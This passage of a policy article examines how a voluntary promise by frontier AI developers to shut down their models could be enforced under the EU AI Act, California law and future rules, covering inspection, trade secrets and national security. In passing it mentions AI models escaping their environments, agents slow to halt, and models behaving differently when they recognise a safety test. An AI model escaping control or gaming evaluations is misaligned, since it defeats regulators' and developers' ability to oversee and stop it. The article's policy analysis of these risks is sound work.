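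The AI Office has the strongest means of checking. Virkkunen has said that the office's first requests asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Evaluators with access to a company's computers could also watch a shutdown drill. But the company could argue that an escape happened during exempt research. The Act requires a stop button or similar control for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but the EU has postponed those rules until at least December 2027. They also do not cover a model merely because it is a frontier model.

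In California, the outcome depends on the company's written framework. If the company promised there to halt all agents within ten minutes, taking nine hours is plainly a violation. The attorney general has a much weaker case if the framework does not mention shutdown. The escape itself might not be reportable, because loss of control is a critical incident under the law only when it causes death or bodily injury.

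In 2024, two years before the Paris Call, California nearly made the shutdown promise compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of all the copies they controlled.

The easiest way to make the Paris promise enforceable would be for each American signatory to copy it into its Californian framework, with a time limit and a yearly drill. From 2028, auditors in Illinois could also ask about it. No parliament would have to act, but each company would have to volunteer for a duty it could otherwise avoid.

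### What stands in the way

The EU has a workable answer to companies' frequent objection that inspectors would expose their trade secrets. When a company faces a fine, the Commission can let a few named outside lawyers and experts see the unredacted file, while the company's own staff see an edited version. A business that claims confidentiality may have to justify the claim for each document. These procedures come from other kinds of regulation, such as competition cases, where rivals' secrets are also at stake.

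Verification is harder. The Future Society, CeSIA and others warned in a letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. When Pisonero Hernández reported on the AI Office for Agence Europe, only 40 of its 140 staff were working on AI safety. A panel of independent scientists advises the office and can alert it to systemic risks. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from "a company blog post".

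Some promises are much easier to verify than others. Safety tests are hard to rely on because a model may behave differently when it recognises one. An inspector can time a shutdown drill that cuts off the model's computing power, and the result doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Forums would make enforcement easier if they chose more promises that can be checked this way.

Competition between companies is a reason to prefer law to promises, because a law can also bind a company's competitors, though only within the law's territory. A developer that dislikes European rules can withhold a model from Europe, as Meta did with some models in 2024. Europeans then lose access to the model, and the rest of the world is no safer.

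National security concerns can prevent an inspection. The White House briefly resisted even British testing of new American models, and would probably object more strongly if the AI Office demanded the weights of an unreleased American model. The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which may include some of the most dangerous systems.

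Rules that depend on one government can end when that government leaves office. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term. State laws are harder to remove, though in December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

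Political change can also help. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and the EU hopes this will make a global agreement on AI more likely, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said it would take time.

### Do soft promises prepare law or delay it?

Voluntary arrangements have become law before. In 1989 two UN bodies introduced a voluntary procedure under which exporting countries would not ship certain banned or restricted chemicals against an importing country's wishes. Governments made it binding in the Rotterdam Convention of 1998. By then officials had used the procedure for nearly a decade and knew it could work.

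AI law shows a similar pattern. Leading laboratories wrote safety frameworks, companies at the Seoul summit promised to publish them, and California legislators then made publication a legal requirement. Legislators find it much easier to require a document that several companies already produce than to invent one. Supporters of voluntary commitments can also argue that they are quicker to make than laws, since the AI Act took more than five years to go from the Commission's proposal to the first enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

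The opposing argument is that companies offer promises to avoid stronger measures. The American chemical industry started a voluntary safety programme, Responsible Care, after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that its members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside it. Like the frontier commitments, the programme had no real penalties at the time, so a company could benefit from the reputation without keeping its promises.

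Non-binding commitments can also weaken the laws that follow them. California's law adopted the idea of a company-written framework and, like the earlier commitments, lets companies choose their own thresholds. CeSIA's complaint about developers setting their own pass mark therefore applies to this binding law almost as well as to the Paris Call.

The timing suggests that promises help most when a legislature is already working on a law. EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened, so the Seoul commitments cannot have caused it. But the frameworks that companies published afterwards gave the drafters of the code material to work from. The United States had no comparable law under way, and the Seoul commitments did not lead to binding federal rules there.

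The shutdown promise could weaken or strengthen the case for a legal duty. Companies can tell legislators that a duty is unnecessary because they have already made the commitment. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and has now promised one of the things the bill would have required, so it will be harder to argue that a shutdown duty is unreasonable.
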